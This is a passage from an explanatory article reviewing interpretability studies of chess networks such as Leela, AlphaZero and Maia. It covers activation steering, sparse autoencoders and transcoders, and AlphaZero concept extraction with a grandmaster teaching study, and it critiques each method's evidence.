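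preference for a concept = sum over legal moves of (probability of the move × change in the concept)

In an invented example, a layer gives 70% probability to a retreat that improves king safety by 0.2 pawns and 30% to a sacrifice that reduces it by 0.3. Its preference for king safety is 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.05 pawns. If a later layer gives each move 50%, the preference falls to −0.05.

The researchers applied the measure to 10,000 positions from games between chess engines. Early and middle layers favoured moves that endangered the enemy king or created threats. Later layers put more weight on moves that protected the player's own king or reduced the opponent's threats, and by the output all four preferences had reached similar levels.

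The late layers also produce much stronger play, so part of this shift may simply be better chess. In most positions an attack on the king doesn't work, and a player who learns that will attack less. Sandmann and colleagues accept that caution is usually sensible but argue that the network applies the same caution in unusual positions where it is wrong.

### Steering against safety

They tested this explanation by changing the activations. For each concept and layer, they calculated which direction of change would most increase the output's preference for the concept, averaged over the engine games. They then shifted the activations on all 64 squares in that direction by α times their average length. A negative α reduces this preference.

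The best setting reduced the weight on countering the opponent's threats, at layer 13 with α = −0.5. It raised the share of puzzles solved in the general set of 10,000 from 88.6% to 92.4%. To avoid overstating the gain, the researchers chose the strength on half of the puzzles and measured the result on the other half, repeating this for 200 random splits. Steering recovered 71.7% of the larger set of forgotten puzzles, which were not used to choose the setting.

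In the general set, steering led Leela to solve 519 puzzles it had previously failed, but also to fail 129 it had previously solved, about 1.5% of its earlier successes. The effect on ordinary games is unknown, because Sandmann and colleagues report no games played by the steered network. Puzzles are a favourable test for bolder play, since each has a winning tactic and the solution is often a sacrifice. In an ordinary position, the same steering could lead Leela to give up a piece for nothing. A match between the steered and unsteered networks would show whether steering improves Leela's chess.

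### Other explanations for the gain

A shift of α = −0.5 moves every square's activations by half their typical length, which is a large disturbance. But disturbance alone doesn't explain the gain, because 50 random directions tested in the same way did much less.

The directions of the successful changes count against another possible explanation, that the vectors work through their connection with the value of the position, which confounds many chess concepts. Stockfish's scores are positive when they favour the player to move, so a general push towards better positions should have the same sign for every concept. But puzzle results improved when Leela gave more weight to its own threats and to the enemy king's weakness, and less to its own king's safety and the opponent's threats.

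Steering might just make Leela prefer captures and checks, which is harder to rule out. Sandmann and colleagues measured how well each concept distinguishes captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves from the other candidates. Concepts that distinguished these moves better also tended to recover more forgotten puzzles, with a correlation of 0.45. But three of the four safety-related concepts worked clearly better than this relationship predicts. The fourth, the player's own king safety, worked only slightly better than predicted and helped only in the last layers. Move type therefore probably explains part of the gain.

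Steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved, compared with 62.4% of the forgotten ones. If steering only stopped late layers from discarding a solution, it should do little for puzzles where no layer had found one. The higher figure for forgotten puzzles suggests that steering does stop late layers from discarding solutions, as well as pushing Leela towards forcing moves.

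An experiment at layer 2 gives more direct evidence of an override. Increasing the weight on the enemy king's weakness at that layer recovered 240 forgotten puzzles in the general set. In these puzzles, the winning move's probability stayed close to its usual values through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log odds came in the last layer. Most of the benefit therefore came from the last layer suppressing the move less.

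Researchers still don't know which components carry out the override. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks of different sizes, but ran the interventions on only one.

### Having an effect and deciding the move

In the puzzle where Black should capture on f1, cutting the single L12H12 link lowers the winning move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. This drop of about 1.8 in log odds is comparable to the average effect Jenner and colleagues found when they patched the 3rd move's target square in solved puzzles. By this measure, look-ahead strongly affects the output, even though Leela retreats the queen with or without the link.

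A large effect on log odds can show that an expert's algorithm influences the network, but not that it determines the move. Researchers should also report how often an intervention changes the network's first choice, and they should include positions where the algorithm and the network disagree. There are few such positions among puzzles the network solves, so the swap test from causal abstraction would detect these disagreements only if it also used puzzles the network fails to solve.

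## Finding features without human labels

Nearly every test so far began with an idea that a player could already name, such as a ladder breaker, king safety or a mate on h4. Researchers can also work in the opposite order. They first split a network's activations into simpler parts without using any chess labels, then look at where each part is active and ask whether a chess player recognises the pattern. They call these parts features, although the word usually means any property of a position. This method can find things that nobody thought to test for. Its weakness is in naming the features, because a person can easily see a familiar pattern in a handful of boards when the network is responding to something else.

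### Matrix factorisation in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues tried this alongside their probes, using non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of numbers by adding up a few recurring patterns. For 10,000 positions, AlphaZero's activations after one block make a table Z with 640,000 rows, one per square, and 256 columns. The method looks for two smaller tables whose product comes close to it:

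Z ≈ ΩF, with no negative numbers in Ω or F

F contains 36 factors, each a pattern of 256 numbers, and Ω gives the weight of each factor on every square. The fit minimizes the squared difference between Z and ΩF. Because the factors can only add up, one can't cancel another, and each tends to represent something that is either present on a square or absent.

To interpret a factor, the researchers shaded the squares of 50 random positions according to its weights. One factor in the first block marked only diagonal moves of up to three squares towards the upper right, so AlphaZero seems to compute longer diagonal moves over several blocks. Another, in the third block, counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square, which would help in judging exchanges. A third factor appeared to mark good moves, including the capture of an undefended queen.

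Each of the 20 blocks has 36 factors, for a total of 720, and most of those in the later blocks remain unexplained. McGrath and colleagues suggest that 36 may be the wrong number of factors, that late activations may no longer describe the square they belong to, or that some factors are too complex to understand without the earlier ones. They regard even the convincing names for factors as provisional until someone tests them quantitatively, ideally by changing the input.

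Another of their experiments shows how an activation can be given the wrong name. They measured, across 1.4 million grandmaster positions, which pieces tend to be on the board when a single activation is high. One activation in the first block responded to a particular arrangement of the squares around e4. Rooks on a1 and a8 also showed up, although they are too far away to affect the activation. They appeared because the arrangement occurs mainly in openings, when the rooks are still in their corners.

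### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Matrix factorisation reduced 256 activations to 36 factors, whereas a sparse autoencoder usually looks for many more features than there are activations. The method assumes that a network can store more features than it has activations if only a few features are active at a time, because their directions in activation space can then overlap without much confusion.

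For a list of activations x, the autoencoder computes the strength fᵢ of each feature, most of them zero, and rebuilds x from them:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + ... + b

Each dᵢ is the feature's direction, and b is a constant. Training looks for the directions, and the rule for computing the strengths, that minimise

reconstruction error + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + ...)

The second term penalises active features. If λ is too small, the autoencoder can spread each concept over many features, and if λ is too large, the reconstruction loses information. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the K strongest features.

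A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it describes what one component of the network computes rather than what the activations contain. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads and a small network called an MLP, which processes each square separately. The transcoder takes the MLP's input and learns to predict its output through a sparse set of features.

Neither method names the features it finds, so someone has to look at the positions, and ideally the squares, where a feature is most active and describe what they have in common.

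### Scoring features against the board

A low reconstruction error doesn't show that the features mean anything, and for most networks nobody knows which features a good decomposition should find. Board games partly solve this problem. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) scored decompositions by how well they recovered known facts about the board.

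The researchers used small language models that had learned chess and Othello from lists of moves. The chess model trained on 16 million human games and never received a picture of the board, so it had to infer the positions of the pieces from the moves. A feature for "knight on f3" is therefore something the model learned, whereas AlphaZero receives the positions of the pieces as input. The researchers wrote functions to check for each of the 768 combinations of piece and square, and for strategic properties such as pins.

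Their first score, coverage, uses precision and recall. Precision is the share of a feature's active cases in which the property is present, and recall is the share of the property's cases in which the feature is active. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

coverage = average over properties of the best F1 that any single feature reaches

A feature that is active in half of all positions with a knight on f3, and never otherwise, has an F1 of 0.67. Adding a second feature that is active only in the other half does not improve coverage, although the two together identify the knight perfectly. The second score accounts for such combinations. It links each feature to every property that the feature indicates with at least 95% precision in 1,000 games, then uses these links to rebuild the board in 1,000 other games.

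When researchers search many features for the one that best matches a concept, some matches look good by luck. If 16,384 features were pure noise and a concept occurred in 50 of 1,000 test positions, the best feature would probably still reach an AUC of about 0.67, where guessing gives 0.5. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the feature on one set of positions and scoring it on another, as Karvonen and colleagues do in their board reconstruction.

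Jiao and colleagues later adopted the approach, scoring their sparse autoencoders for Maia-2 against 93 labelled chess concepts because reconstruction error alone couldn't show whether the features captured anything about chess. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that such scores depend on what researchers expect to find. A decomposition that recovered only unfamiliar but important features would score badly.

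### Naming features in Maia-3

Monroe and colleagues applied a transcoder to Maia-3, a transformer that predicts human moves with 57.1% accuracy. Its tokens are squares, so each feature activation belongs to a particular square. Jiao and colleagues, who studied Maia-2, had to average over tokens that don't correspond to squares. Some features in Maia-3 made little sense from whole positions but became clear once Monroe and colleagues could see which square was active.

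Monroe and colleagues decomposed the fourth and fifth of the network's eight layers with a cross-layer transcoder. Features from the fourth layer help to predict the MLP output of both layers, so a single feature can represent a result that matters in both. The reconstruction error was 1.6%. They report that many of the 8,192 features respond to tactics such as forks and pins and are most active on the squares involved.

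The published notes cover the first 38 features in an arbitrary numbering, so they are close to a random sample. Six features are labelled "Not interpretable" and one "Not fully interpretable". The other 31 (82%) have names. Some names are precise, such as an enemy knight pinned by the player's bishop, or a square from which the player's knight could give check. Others are looser, such as "Either a rook in the corner or a center pawn movement option". Two features in the same layer have almost identical names, which describe squares controlled by pawns of both sides, so at least one name must leave out whatever distinguishes them.

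The 82% probably overstates how much of the network a player could name. Monroe and colleagues chose these two layers partly because early checks suggested their features were the easiest to interpret. They also took the example positions from the games used to train the transcoder, and they don't report testing the names on other positions. Finding human concepts here also wouldn't be surprising, since Maia-3, unlike AlphaZero, learned from human games.

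### Half a million features in Leela

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* decomposed all 15 layers of BT4, the newer Leela network, into features. It used transcoders for the MLPs and a similar method for attention, in which each feature carries a single number between squares. An analyst can therefore see where a feature is active and which squares contributed to it. Each layer has 16,384 MLP features and 16,384 attention features, which makes 491,520 across the network, but at most 30 of each kind are active on any square in a layer.

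The reconstruction is less accurate for BT4 than for Maia-3. Its error is up to 30% of the size of the original output. It explains at least 60% of the variance, and it explains the least for attention in the middle layers. The features therefore leave out some of BT4's computation.

Three chess players, rated from over 1000 to over 2100, scored from 1 to 5 how consistent the features' active squares looked. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, attention features 3.73 and the MLP's individual neurons 2.05. The features are easier for people to recognise than single neurons, but players could still give the wrong name to a feature that looks consistent.

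For 21 features, the researchers turned the name into a rule and checked it square by square. The table shows some of the results.

| Proposed meaning of the feature | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| Target square of the move BT4 prefers | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| Enemy piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Square where the player's queen or rook can give mate | 64.5% | 75.2% |
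| Square where the enemy queen threatens mate | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| Square of the same colour as the player's king's square | 100% | 8.6% |

Precision is hard to interpret without knowing how common the property is. Half of all squares have the same colour as the king's square, so a feature active at random would reach 50% on the last row. Mating squares are rare, so 64.5% is far better than chance. The researchers say their rules count even weak activity on the wrong square as an error, so these figures may somewhat understate the features' precision.

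Low recall shows that a feature's name is too broad. The feature for the enemy queen's mate threats is inactive in 90% of such threats, so its inactivity doesn't mean that BT4 failed to detect a threat. The researchers suspect feature splitting, in which a decomposition divides one human concept among several narrower features. A better name would specify which threats activate the feature.

The researchers chose these 21 features, about one in every 23,000, as interpretable examples. Naming all the features would take a person more than 8,000 hours at one minute each. Language models could name them faster, but the researchers found their descriptions unreliable even when the models received the board and the active squares.

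### Testing a name by changing the feature

Researchers can also test a feature's name by changing the feature and checking whether the effect fits the name. The same study did this in the position described earlier, where BT4 misses a mate in one on h7 and removing White's g2 pawn helps it find the mate. One feature is thought to mean "the player's own pawn". If it does, removing that feature on g2 should have the same effect as removing the pawn.

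| Move | Original position | Pawn removed from the board | Feature removed on g2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes on h7, mate | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| Pawn takes on g7 | 35.8% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Queen takes on d7 | 26.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The match is very close and much more specific than a fall in the probability of the right move, but a pawn's location is about the simplest thing a feature could represent.

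A harder case was a feature for the squares that an enemy rook defends along its row. It was active on g7 but not on h7, because a black knight on g7 blocks the rook. When the researchers copied its activity to h7, the probability of the mate fell from 28.8% to 9.3%, as expected if BT4 now treated h7 as defended. Copying an unrelated feature to h7 at the same strength would show whether the drop depends on what the rook feature represents.

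Three other features carry information about the white bishop that supports the mate. Blocking what they receive from the bishop's square lowered the mate's probability only to 23.4%. Subtracting twice their usual contribution lowered it to 0.7%, which the researchers take as a sign that other features normally compensate. But subtracting a contribution twice does more than remove it, so the smaller drop is a better measure of how much the choice depends on these features.

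### Random features and untrained networks

Comparisons with random features are easy to run, and some studies include them, such as Jiao and colleagues' work on steering Maia-2. In BT4, the directions of the three bishop features had similarities of 0.82 to 0.97, where 1 means identical, compared with an average of 0.17 for a random baseline. The three features therefore probably carry much the same information.

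Neither the Maia-3 nor the BT4 study reports decomposing an untrained copy of its network. This matters most for the simplest features, because the input already encodes which piece stands on each square. A sparse decomposition would probably find an "opponent's knight" feature even in a network with random parameters, but it would be much less likely to find a feature for mating squares. McGrath and colleagues warn that another interpretability method, which highlights the parts of an input that seem to matter for a prediction, produced pictures that looked the same for trained and untrained networks. Asking players to name features from both kinds of network, without telling them which is which, would show how often they name features that training did not produce.

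### Known and unknown concepts

Sparse autoencoders have disappointed some language model researchers. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the disappointing results come from tasks that start with a known concept, and that the method is better suited to discovering unknown ones.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used the autoencoders' features did no better than classifiers trained directly on the activations. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found that four simpler methods detected them better than sparse autoencoders did. Prompting and further training also worked better for steering a model's answers towards a concept.

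The features come from an imperfect copy of the activations, so they can't contain more information than the originals. A probe is a more direct tool for testing whether Leela represents mobility, but it can't find concepts that nobody thought to test for. In one of Peng and colleagues' examples, a language model wrote a rhyming couplet, and a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the line ending in that word. The researchers didn't need to guess the word beforehand.

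A feature's mistakes also matter less in discovery. A feature that misses half the cases of a concept is a poor detector, but it can still suggest the concept. Researchers can then label positions directly and test the idea without the feature. In chess, they could look for features that are unusually active where Leela disagrees with strong players, describe them as rules, and check whether the rules predict disagreement in new positions.

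The division isn't strict. Peng and colleagues accept that sparse autoencoders may also become competitive on tasks involving known concepts, and that some researchers consider these tasks more important. Jiao and colleagues had moderate success with one such task, steering Maia-2.

Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher could not have specified it as the answer in advance, even if it is familiar once found. The pin features in Maia-3 fit that description. Finding them without labels is not evidence about whether chess theory lacks anything.

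### What an unnamed feature shows

An unnamed feature might represent a strategic idea that no human has had, but several more ordinary explanations are at least as likely. It may be a by-product of the decomposition, especially where the reconstruction is poor. It may be a fragment of a familiar concept, or an intermediate result that means something only to the next layer. Some features in BT4 are active so often that the positions that activate them most strongly reveal little. The three players who rated BT4's features also had limited chess skill. The best of them lost all five games against BT4 playing without search, and a grandmaster might recognise some of the features that these players could not.

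The training positions create a bias in the other direction. The decompositions of Maia-3 and BT4 were trained on human games from Lichess. Leaving out an idea that matters only in positions people seldom reach would add little to the reconstruction error, so training is unlikely to produce a feature for it. The strategies most foreign to human play could therefore be missing from the list of features. Training the decomposition on Leela's own games would reduce this problem.

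To argue that a feature represents a new idea, a researcher would first check that it reappears when the decomposition is rerun with a different random seed. Removing the feature should change Leela's moves more than removing random features of similar strength, and the researcher should check with a strong engine that the moves it supports are good. The researcher would also have to state the idea clearly enough to predict where the feature will be active.

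A strategy can also be new to human players even if all the features behind it already have names. In one middlegame position, BT4 favoured a knight sacrifice on e5, the only move that kept White's advantage. The researchers thought even their strongest annotator might miss it and make a natural developing move instead. Yet they could describe the features behind the choice in ordinary chess terms, such as opening a file for a rook and preparing a queen move that threatens mate. A player could know all of these ideas and still not combine or weigh them as BT4 did.

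## Extracting concepts missing from human games

A decomposition lists whatever features a network uses, whether or not people already know them. Schut and colleagues looked only for concepts that AlphaZero uses and people don't know. They took positions that a slightly weaker AlphaZero would play differently and searched the activations for a direction that could explain the stronger version's choice. They posted the study as a preprint, *Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, in 2023 and published a revised version in PNAS in 2025. Some details appear only in the preprint.

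They define a concept as a unit of knowledge. "Knowledge" means that it has to be useful, so a player or program that learns it should do better on new problems. "Unit" means that it should contain nothing irrelevant. They also assume each concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and accept that the method will miss any concept the network stores in another form.

### Positions where two versions disagree

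The two versions of AlphaZero were 75 Elo points apart. By the standard Elo formula, the stronger one should score about 0.61 points per game against the weaker, counting a draw as half a point. The preprint gives 0.68, which would correspond to a gap of about 130 points. Schut and colleagues went through AlphaZero's games and kept the positions where the two policies ranked different moves first.

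The idea is that the stronger version has learned something in the meantime, and that what AlphaZero learns late is likely to be complex. This is only a rough guide, because two moves can be equally good and further training may swap their order for no particular reason. People may also already know a concept that the network learns late. AlphaGo Zero understood ladders only late in its training, but human players learn them as beginners. Schut and colleagues accept this, so they later filter for novelty separately.

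### Comparing the chosen line with rejected ones

They then run Monte Carlo tree search on each position. The search settles on one line of play, and it also leaves behind many lines that it explored and rated lower, either by value or by number of visits. AlphaZero might prefer the chosen line for one of three reasons:

- It increases something good, such as the activity of the pieces.
- It avoids increasing something bad, such as the danger of losing a piece.
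- The lines are about equally good and the choice is arbitrary.

Schut and colleagues discard pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts, which should remove most of the arbitrary choices. For the remaining pairs, they look for a vector v that solves

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + ... such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations at step t of the chosen and rejected lines. The product v · z is a weighted sum of the activations, as in a linear probe, and is the position's score for the concept. The chosen line must score at least as high as the rejected one at every step. They reverse the inequality to find concepts that AlphaZero avoids, and use every second position for concepts that matter to only one side.

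The minimised sum is the same kind of penalty that McGrath and colleagues put on their probes. Here it is used to keep irrelevant information out of a concept.

A single rejected line rules out few vectors, so the researchers add others that branch off from the chosen line at later moves. For a chosen line of T positions, they start one rejected line at each of the first T − 5 steps. A chosen line of eight positions would therefore be compared with three rejected lines, though the later ones share their first positions with the chosen line and add no information at those positions.

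### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a layer had only two activations, and the chosen and rejected lines were two steps long. These numbers are invented.

| Step | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, −1) |
| 2 | (4, 2) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |

The first activation is higher in the chosen line at both steps. The second is lower at the first step and higher at the second. The vector (1, 1) scores the chosen line higher by 1 and then by 3, so it meets the constraints, and its entries add up to 2. The vector (0.5, 0) scores the chosen line higher by 1 at both steps, and its entries add up to 0.5. It gives no weight to the second activation, which was not consistently higher in the chosen line.

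But the vector (0, 0) is smaller still. It gives every position a score of zero, and since the constraint allows equality, it satisfies every comparison. Taken literally, the problem as printed always has the zero vector as its solution. The usual remedy is to demand a margin:

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ + 1

With this change, the constraints in the example become 2v₁ − v₂ ≥ 1 and 2v₁ + v₂ ≥ 1, and (0.5, 0) is the unique answer. The size of the margin doesn't matter, because doubling it only doubles v. In the preprint's appendix, Schut and colleagues repeat the original constraint and name the software they used to solve the problem, but they don't give a margin or any other condition that would exclude zero. They must have used one in practice, because a zero vector would have passed every comparison in their tests, and their vectors did not. Anyone trying to reproduce the method would have to guess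 the condition.

The real layer has 16,384 activations, so there are far more ways to meet the constraints than in the example. If each activation were equally likely to be higher in either line at every step, independently of the others, one in 1,024 would be higher in the chosen line at all ten steps by chance. That is 16 activations on average, any of which could be mistaken for a concept. Real activations change gradually from move to move, so chance matches may be more common than this. Schut and colleagues say that some or many of their vectors apply to only one position or represent known ideas. A vector from this step is a candidate, and the evidence for it has to come from other positions.

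### Does it find concepts that people already know?

The researchers tested the method on concepts with human labels. For a concept that can be recognized from a single position, positions with the concept must score higher on the vector than positions without it. The researchers used 80% of the data to find each vector and measured how often the constraints held in the other 20%.

| Known concepts | Layer 19 | Layer 23 |
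|---|---|---|
| Pieces | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Stockfish concepts | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Strategic Test Suite | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Openings in general | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Individual openings | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Layer 19 is the last layer before the network splits into its two heads, and layer 23 is in the policy head. A vector that scored positions at random would reach about 0.5.

The 0.99 for pieces shows that the optimisation works, but AlphaZero receives the pieces in its input, so the concept was easy to find. The Stockfish concepts are a harder test, and 0.76 is a modest result. Part of the shortfall may come from the labels, which mark a position as having the concept only if its score is in the top 5%.

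The Strategic Test Suite is the closest to the method's purpose because it involves whole lines of play. The earlier objection that a vector might just track value applies to the 0.92 and to every vector the method extracts without labels. Both heads read from layer 19, so that layer must contain information about who is winning in some form.

As described earlier, amplifying a theme's vector increased the number of solved puzzles. This shows that the later layers respond to the direction, which the table does not show. Those vectors stood for human themes, so the result only makes it more plausible that an unlabelled vector also influences AlphaZero's moves. One would still have to amplify that vector to find out.

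### Teaching the concept to a weaker network

The first filter keeps only concepts that another network can learn. It works as follows:

1. Run the search on new positions and keep those where the vector scores the chosen line at least as high as a rejected one at every step. These positions are the concept's prototypes.
2. Choose as the student the latest checkpoint of AlphaZero that picks the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the prototypes.
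3. Train the student on some of the prototypes to imitate the final version's policy.
4. Measure how often the two agree on the remaining prototypes.

The training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, added up over the training positions:

divergence = sum over moves of p_teacher × log(p_teacher / p_student)

The KL divergence between the teacher's and student's policies is zero when they are identical and large when the student gives little probability to moves that are likely under the teacher's policy. If the teacher gives a move 80% and the student 5%, that move contributes 0.8 × ln 16, or about 2.2.

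A weak network will improve by studying almost any positions with a stronger one. Schut and colleagues therefore trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and tested every student on both prototypes and random positions. In the examples they show, students learned a concept's prototypes much better from other prototypes than from random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, one student, a checkpoint from 16,000 steps into training, did as well on new prototypes as it would have after another 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play.

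This is good evidence that the prototypes share something that carries over to new positions, which a vector fitted to one position by luck would be unlikely to produce. A pure value vector should also fail, because nearly every position would count as one of its prototypes, so no more could be learned from them than from random positions.

The evidence that a single idea connects a vector's prototypes is weaker. The vector only selects the positions, and the student learns from the teacher's moves. If the prototypes for one vector all came from similar openings or had similar pawn structures, studying some would help with the others even if no single idea connected them. Students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions did, so prototypes seem to be better training material in general. A stricter comparison would use positions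 that have similar material and pawn structures to the prototypes but do not satisfy the vector's constraints.

Choosing the student in this way removed 97.6% of the candidates. Neither version of the paper explains exactly how. An untrained network would agree with AlphaZero on fewer than 20% of almost any set of positions, so some checkpoint should always qualify. The researchers say that the student must understand chess, so perhaps they excluded checkpoints that were too weak. If so, the filter mostly removed concepts that AlphaZero had learned early and vectors whose prototypes were ordinary positions that any decent checkpoint plays well.

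### Counting directions in two sets of games

The second filter, for novelty, relies on a comparison that Schut and colleagues first used to decide which layers to search. They ran AlphaZero's network on 17,184 positions from its own games and as many from games by human grandmasters, then calculated the rank of each set of activations.

The rank of a set of vectors is the number of independent directions needed to build every vector in the set. The vectors (1, 0), (2, 0) and (5, 0) all lie along one direction, so their rank is 1, and adding (0, 3) raises it to 2.

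| | Input | Layer 19 | Layer 20 | Layer 21 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | 730 | 7,857 | 64 | 86 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 64 | 88 | 6,771 |
| Highest possible | 7,616 | 16,384 | 64 | 256 | 16,384 |

At layer 19, AlphaZero's games span 412 more directions than human games, a difference of about 5%. The difference is about 3.5% at layer 23 and almost zero at layers 20 and 21, which belong to the value head. The researchers therefore looked for new concepts in layers 19 and 23.

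The novelty filter asks whether a concept vector fits better with the directions from AlphaZero's games or with those from human games. For each set of games, the researchers take the k most important directions and find the combination that comes closest to the concept vector. The remaining squared distance is the error:

novelty = error with k human directions − error with k AlphaZero directions

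Using the same k for both matters, because AlphaZero's games have more directions to offer and would otherwise have an advantage.

Take the vector (0.5, 0) from the earlier example and let k be 1. If the main direction in human games is (0.6, 0.8), the closest multiple of it is (0.18, 0.24), which leaves an error of 0.16. If AlphaZero's main direction is (0.8, 0.6), the closest multiple is (0.32, 0.24), with an error of 0.09. The novelty is the difference, 0.07, so the concept passes for this k. The filter keeps only concepts that pass for every k the researchers tried.

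The second filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

### The queen goes to c1

In one of the selected prototypes, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack Black's weakened king on f8, and a rook can capture on h5. Schut and colleagues write that most players would capture because it continues the attack. AlphaZero instead moves the queen to c1 to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure on Black's king and gives Black time to prepare, but according to the researchers, it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

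They describe the concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and warn that any such label oversimplifies. Chess books already teach players to switch their attack from one wing to the other when the defender's pieces are tied down. Switching here seems unusual because a direct attack looks so promising. AlphaZero may therefore differ from human players in judging when a familiar plan applies.

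Schut and colleagues would count that as a discovery, because their definition of superhuman knowledge includes new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge. They also point out that any description in words will resemble existing concepts, since the words already have meanings. That is a fair point, but it makes the claim that a concept is new hard to refute, because a familiar-sounding description can be blamed on the language.

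It is easier to test whether the vector stands for one idea. One could mix its prototypes with those of other concepts, give strong players the description and a few examples, and ask them to pick out the vector's remaining prototypes. If they did no better than chance, either the description is wrong or the positions share no idea that a person can recognise. The researchers concede that it may not be immediately clear what two prototypes of another concept have in common.

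### How well does the filter measure novelty?

The comparison measures how AlphaZero's network responds to positions from human games, not what human players know. It can therefore treat a concept as new when players already know it, or as known when they don't.

AlphaZero trained only on its own games, so its network may have learned finer distinctions among positions from those games. Human games would then produce fewer directions because the network had less training on their positions, even if the players understood those positions fully. Conversely, if both players in a grandmaster game overlooked a plan like Qc1, AlphaZero's network could still represent the plan, and its direction would be credited to the human games.

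Repeating the comparison in a network trained on human games, such as Maia-3, would help explain the difference. If AlphaZero's games also spanned more directions in that network, the difference would probably come from the positions themselves. If human games spanned more, the explanation would be that each network's representations vary in more directions on the kind of games it was trained on.

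The rank is a loose count of concepts, and Schut and colleagues call it an informal proxy. It counts a direction that matters in one position the same as a direction that matters in thousands. In the small example above, adding (0, 0.001) would have raised the rank as much as adding (0, 3), unless the calculation treats very small numbers as zero. In principle, 412 unusual positions among the 17,184 could produce the whole difference at layer 19. The researchers used more positions than the layer has activations so that sample size would not limit the rank, but this doesn't show how much the rank varies by chance. Splitting the human games in half and comparing the ranks of the two halves would give some idea.

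They also use the ranks at the input to argue that AlphaZero's games do not simply contain a wider variety of positions. The input, however, records each piece separately, and its rank says little about combinations. Imagine positions that differ only in whether White's king is on g1 or h1 and whether a rook is on e1 or f1. Three of the four combinations already determine the fourth:

(h1, e1) = (g1, e1) + (h1, f1) − (g1, f1)

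Adding the fourth combination therefore leaves the rank of the input unchanged. But if a later layer has an activation for "king on h1 and rook on e1", adding it can raise the rank at that layer. So AlphaZero's games could contain many more unusual combinations of pieces than human games, yet have nearly the same rank at the input and a higher rank at layer 19.

Positions can be unusual without reflecting superhuman knowledge. Games between beginners, or games with random moves, also contain many arrangements that grandmasters never reach. Measuring their rank at layer 19 would be an easy control. If it were higher than that of grandmaster games, this would not mean that beginners know more concepts. The comparison would show how much of the 5% could be explained by unusual positions alone.

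The filter for individual vectors has a further bias, because the method extracts them from positions in AlphaZero's own games. Such vectors are likely to fit those games a little better whether or not they represent anything new, and the filter only compares which error is smaller, with no minimum difference. It is therefore not surprising that almost three quarters of the vectors passed. A more informative test would extract vectors from human games in the same way and count how many the filter rejects. The filter should also reject the human themes of the Strategic Test Suite.

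Finally, players know many things that rarely appear in their games. They may reject a plan because it takes too long to calculate, or because a simpler move gives the opponent more chances to go wrong. In other cases, the opponent prevents the plan. A sample of 17,184 positions is also tiny compared with the record of human games and the analysis in books. On the other hand, people have studied AlphaZero's games since their publication, and a 2019 book, *Game Changer*, analysed some of the ideas that recur in them. If the human sample includes recent games by players who adopted those ideas, a concept that AlphaZero discovered could be mistaken for existing human knowledge.

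In the main text of the published paper, Schut and colleagues present the ranks as evidence that AlphaZero has superhuman knowledge. In the abstract, they more cautiously place the concepts "at the frontier of human understanding", a claim that rests on their work with players. The ranks and novelty scores support only the narrower claim that the surviving vectors fit activations from AlphaZero's games somewhat better than activations from grandmaster games. Finding out whether the ideas were new to people requires evidence from people, and the researchers gave prototypes of the surviving concepts to four of the world's best grandmasters.

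## Teaching the extracted concepts to grandmasters

The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions and ranked in the top 0.004% of internationally rated players. Schut and colleagues chose players this strong because they suspected that only experts at the frontier of chess knowledge could learn ideas beyond it.

### Before and after seeing AlphaZero's moves

Each concept's prototypes became puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the answer. Schut and colleagues had the players work at home in three phases:

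1. For two hours, each player chose moves in 12 or 16 positions, four for each of three or four concepts.
2. For one hour, the player studied the same positions together with the continuations AlphaZero's search preferred.
3. For another two hours, the player chose moves in new positions from the same concepts.

The players received no explanation in words and were not told which positions belonged to the same concept. They wrote down their reasoning, and a right move with the wrong reasoning counted as wrong. Each player was given different concepts, and the study covered 13 in all.

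Schut and colleagues say that each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles. These totals seem to include the first set twice, once without the solutions and once with them. Three of the players therefore saw 24 different positions, and the fourth saw 31.

### A gain of 11 positions

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Extra positions | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 5 | 42 |
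| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 3 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 2 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 1 | 9 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | 11 | 22 |

All four players improved, but the fourth solved only one more position. The published gain for that player is 6%, which would fit 7 correct answers out of 16 rather than 15.

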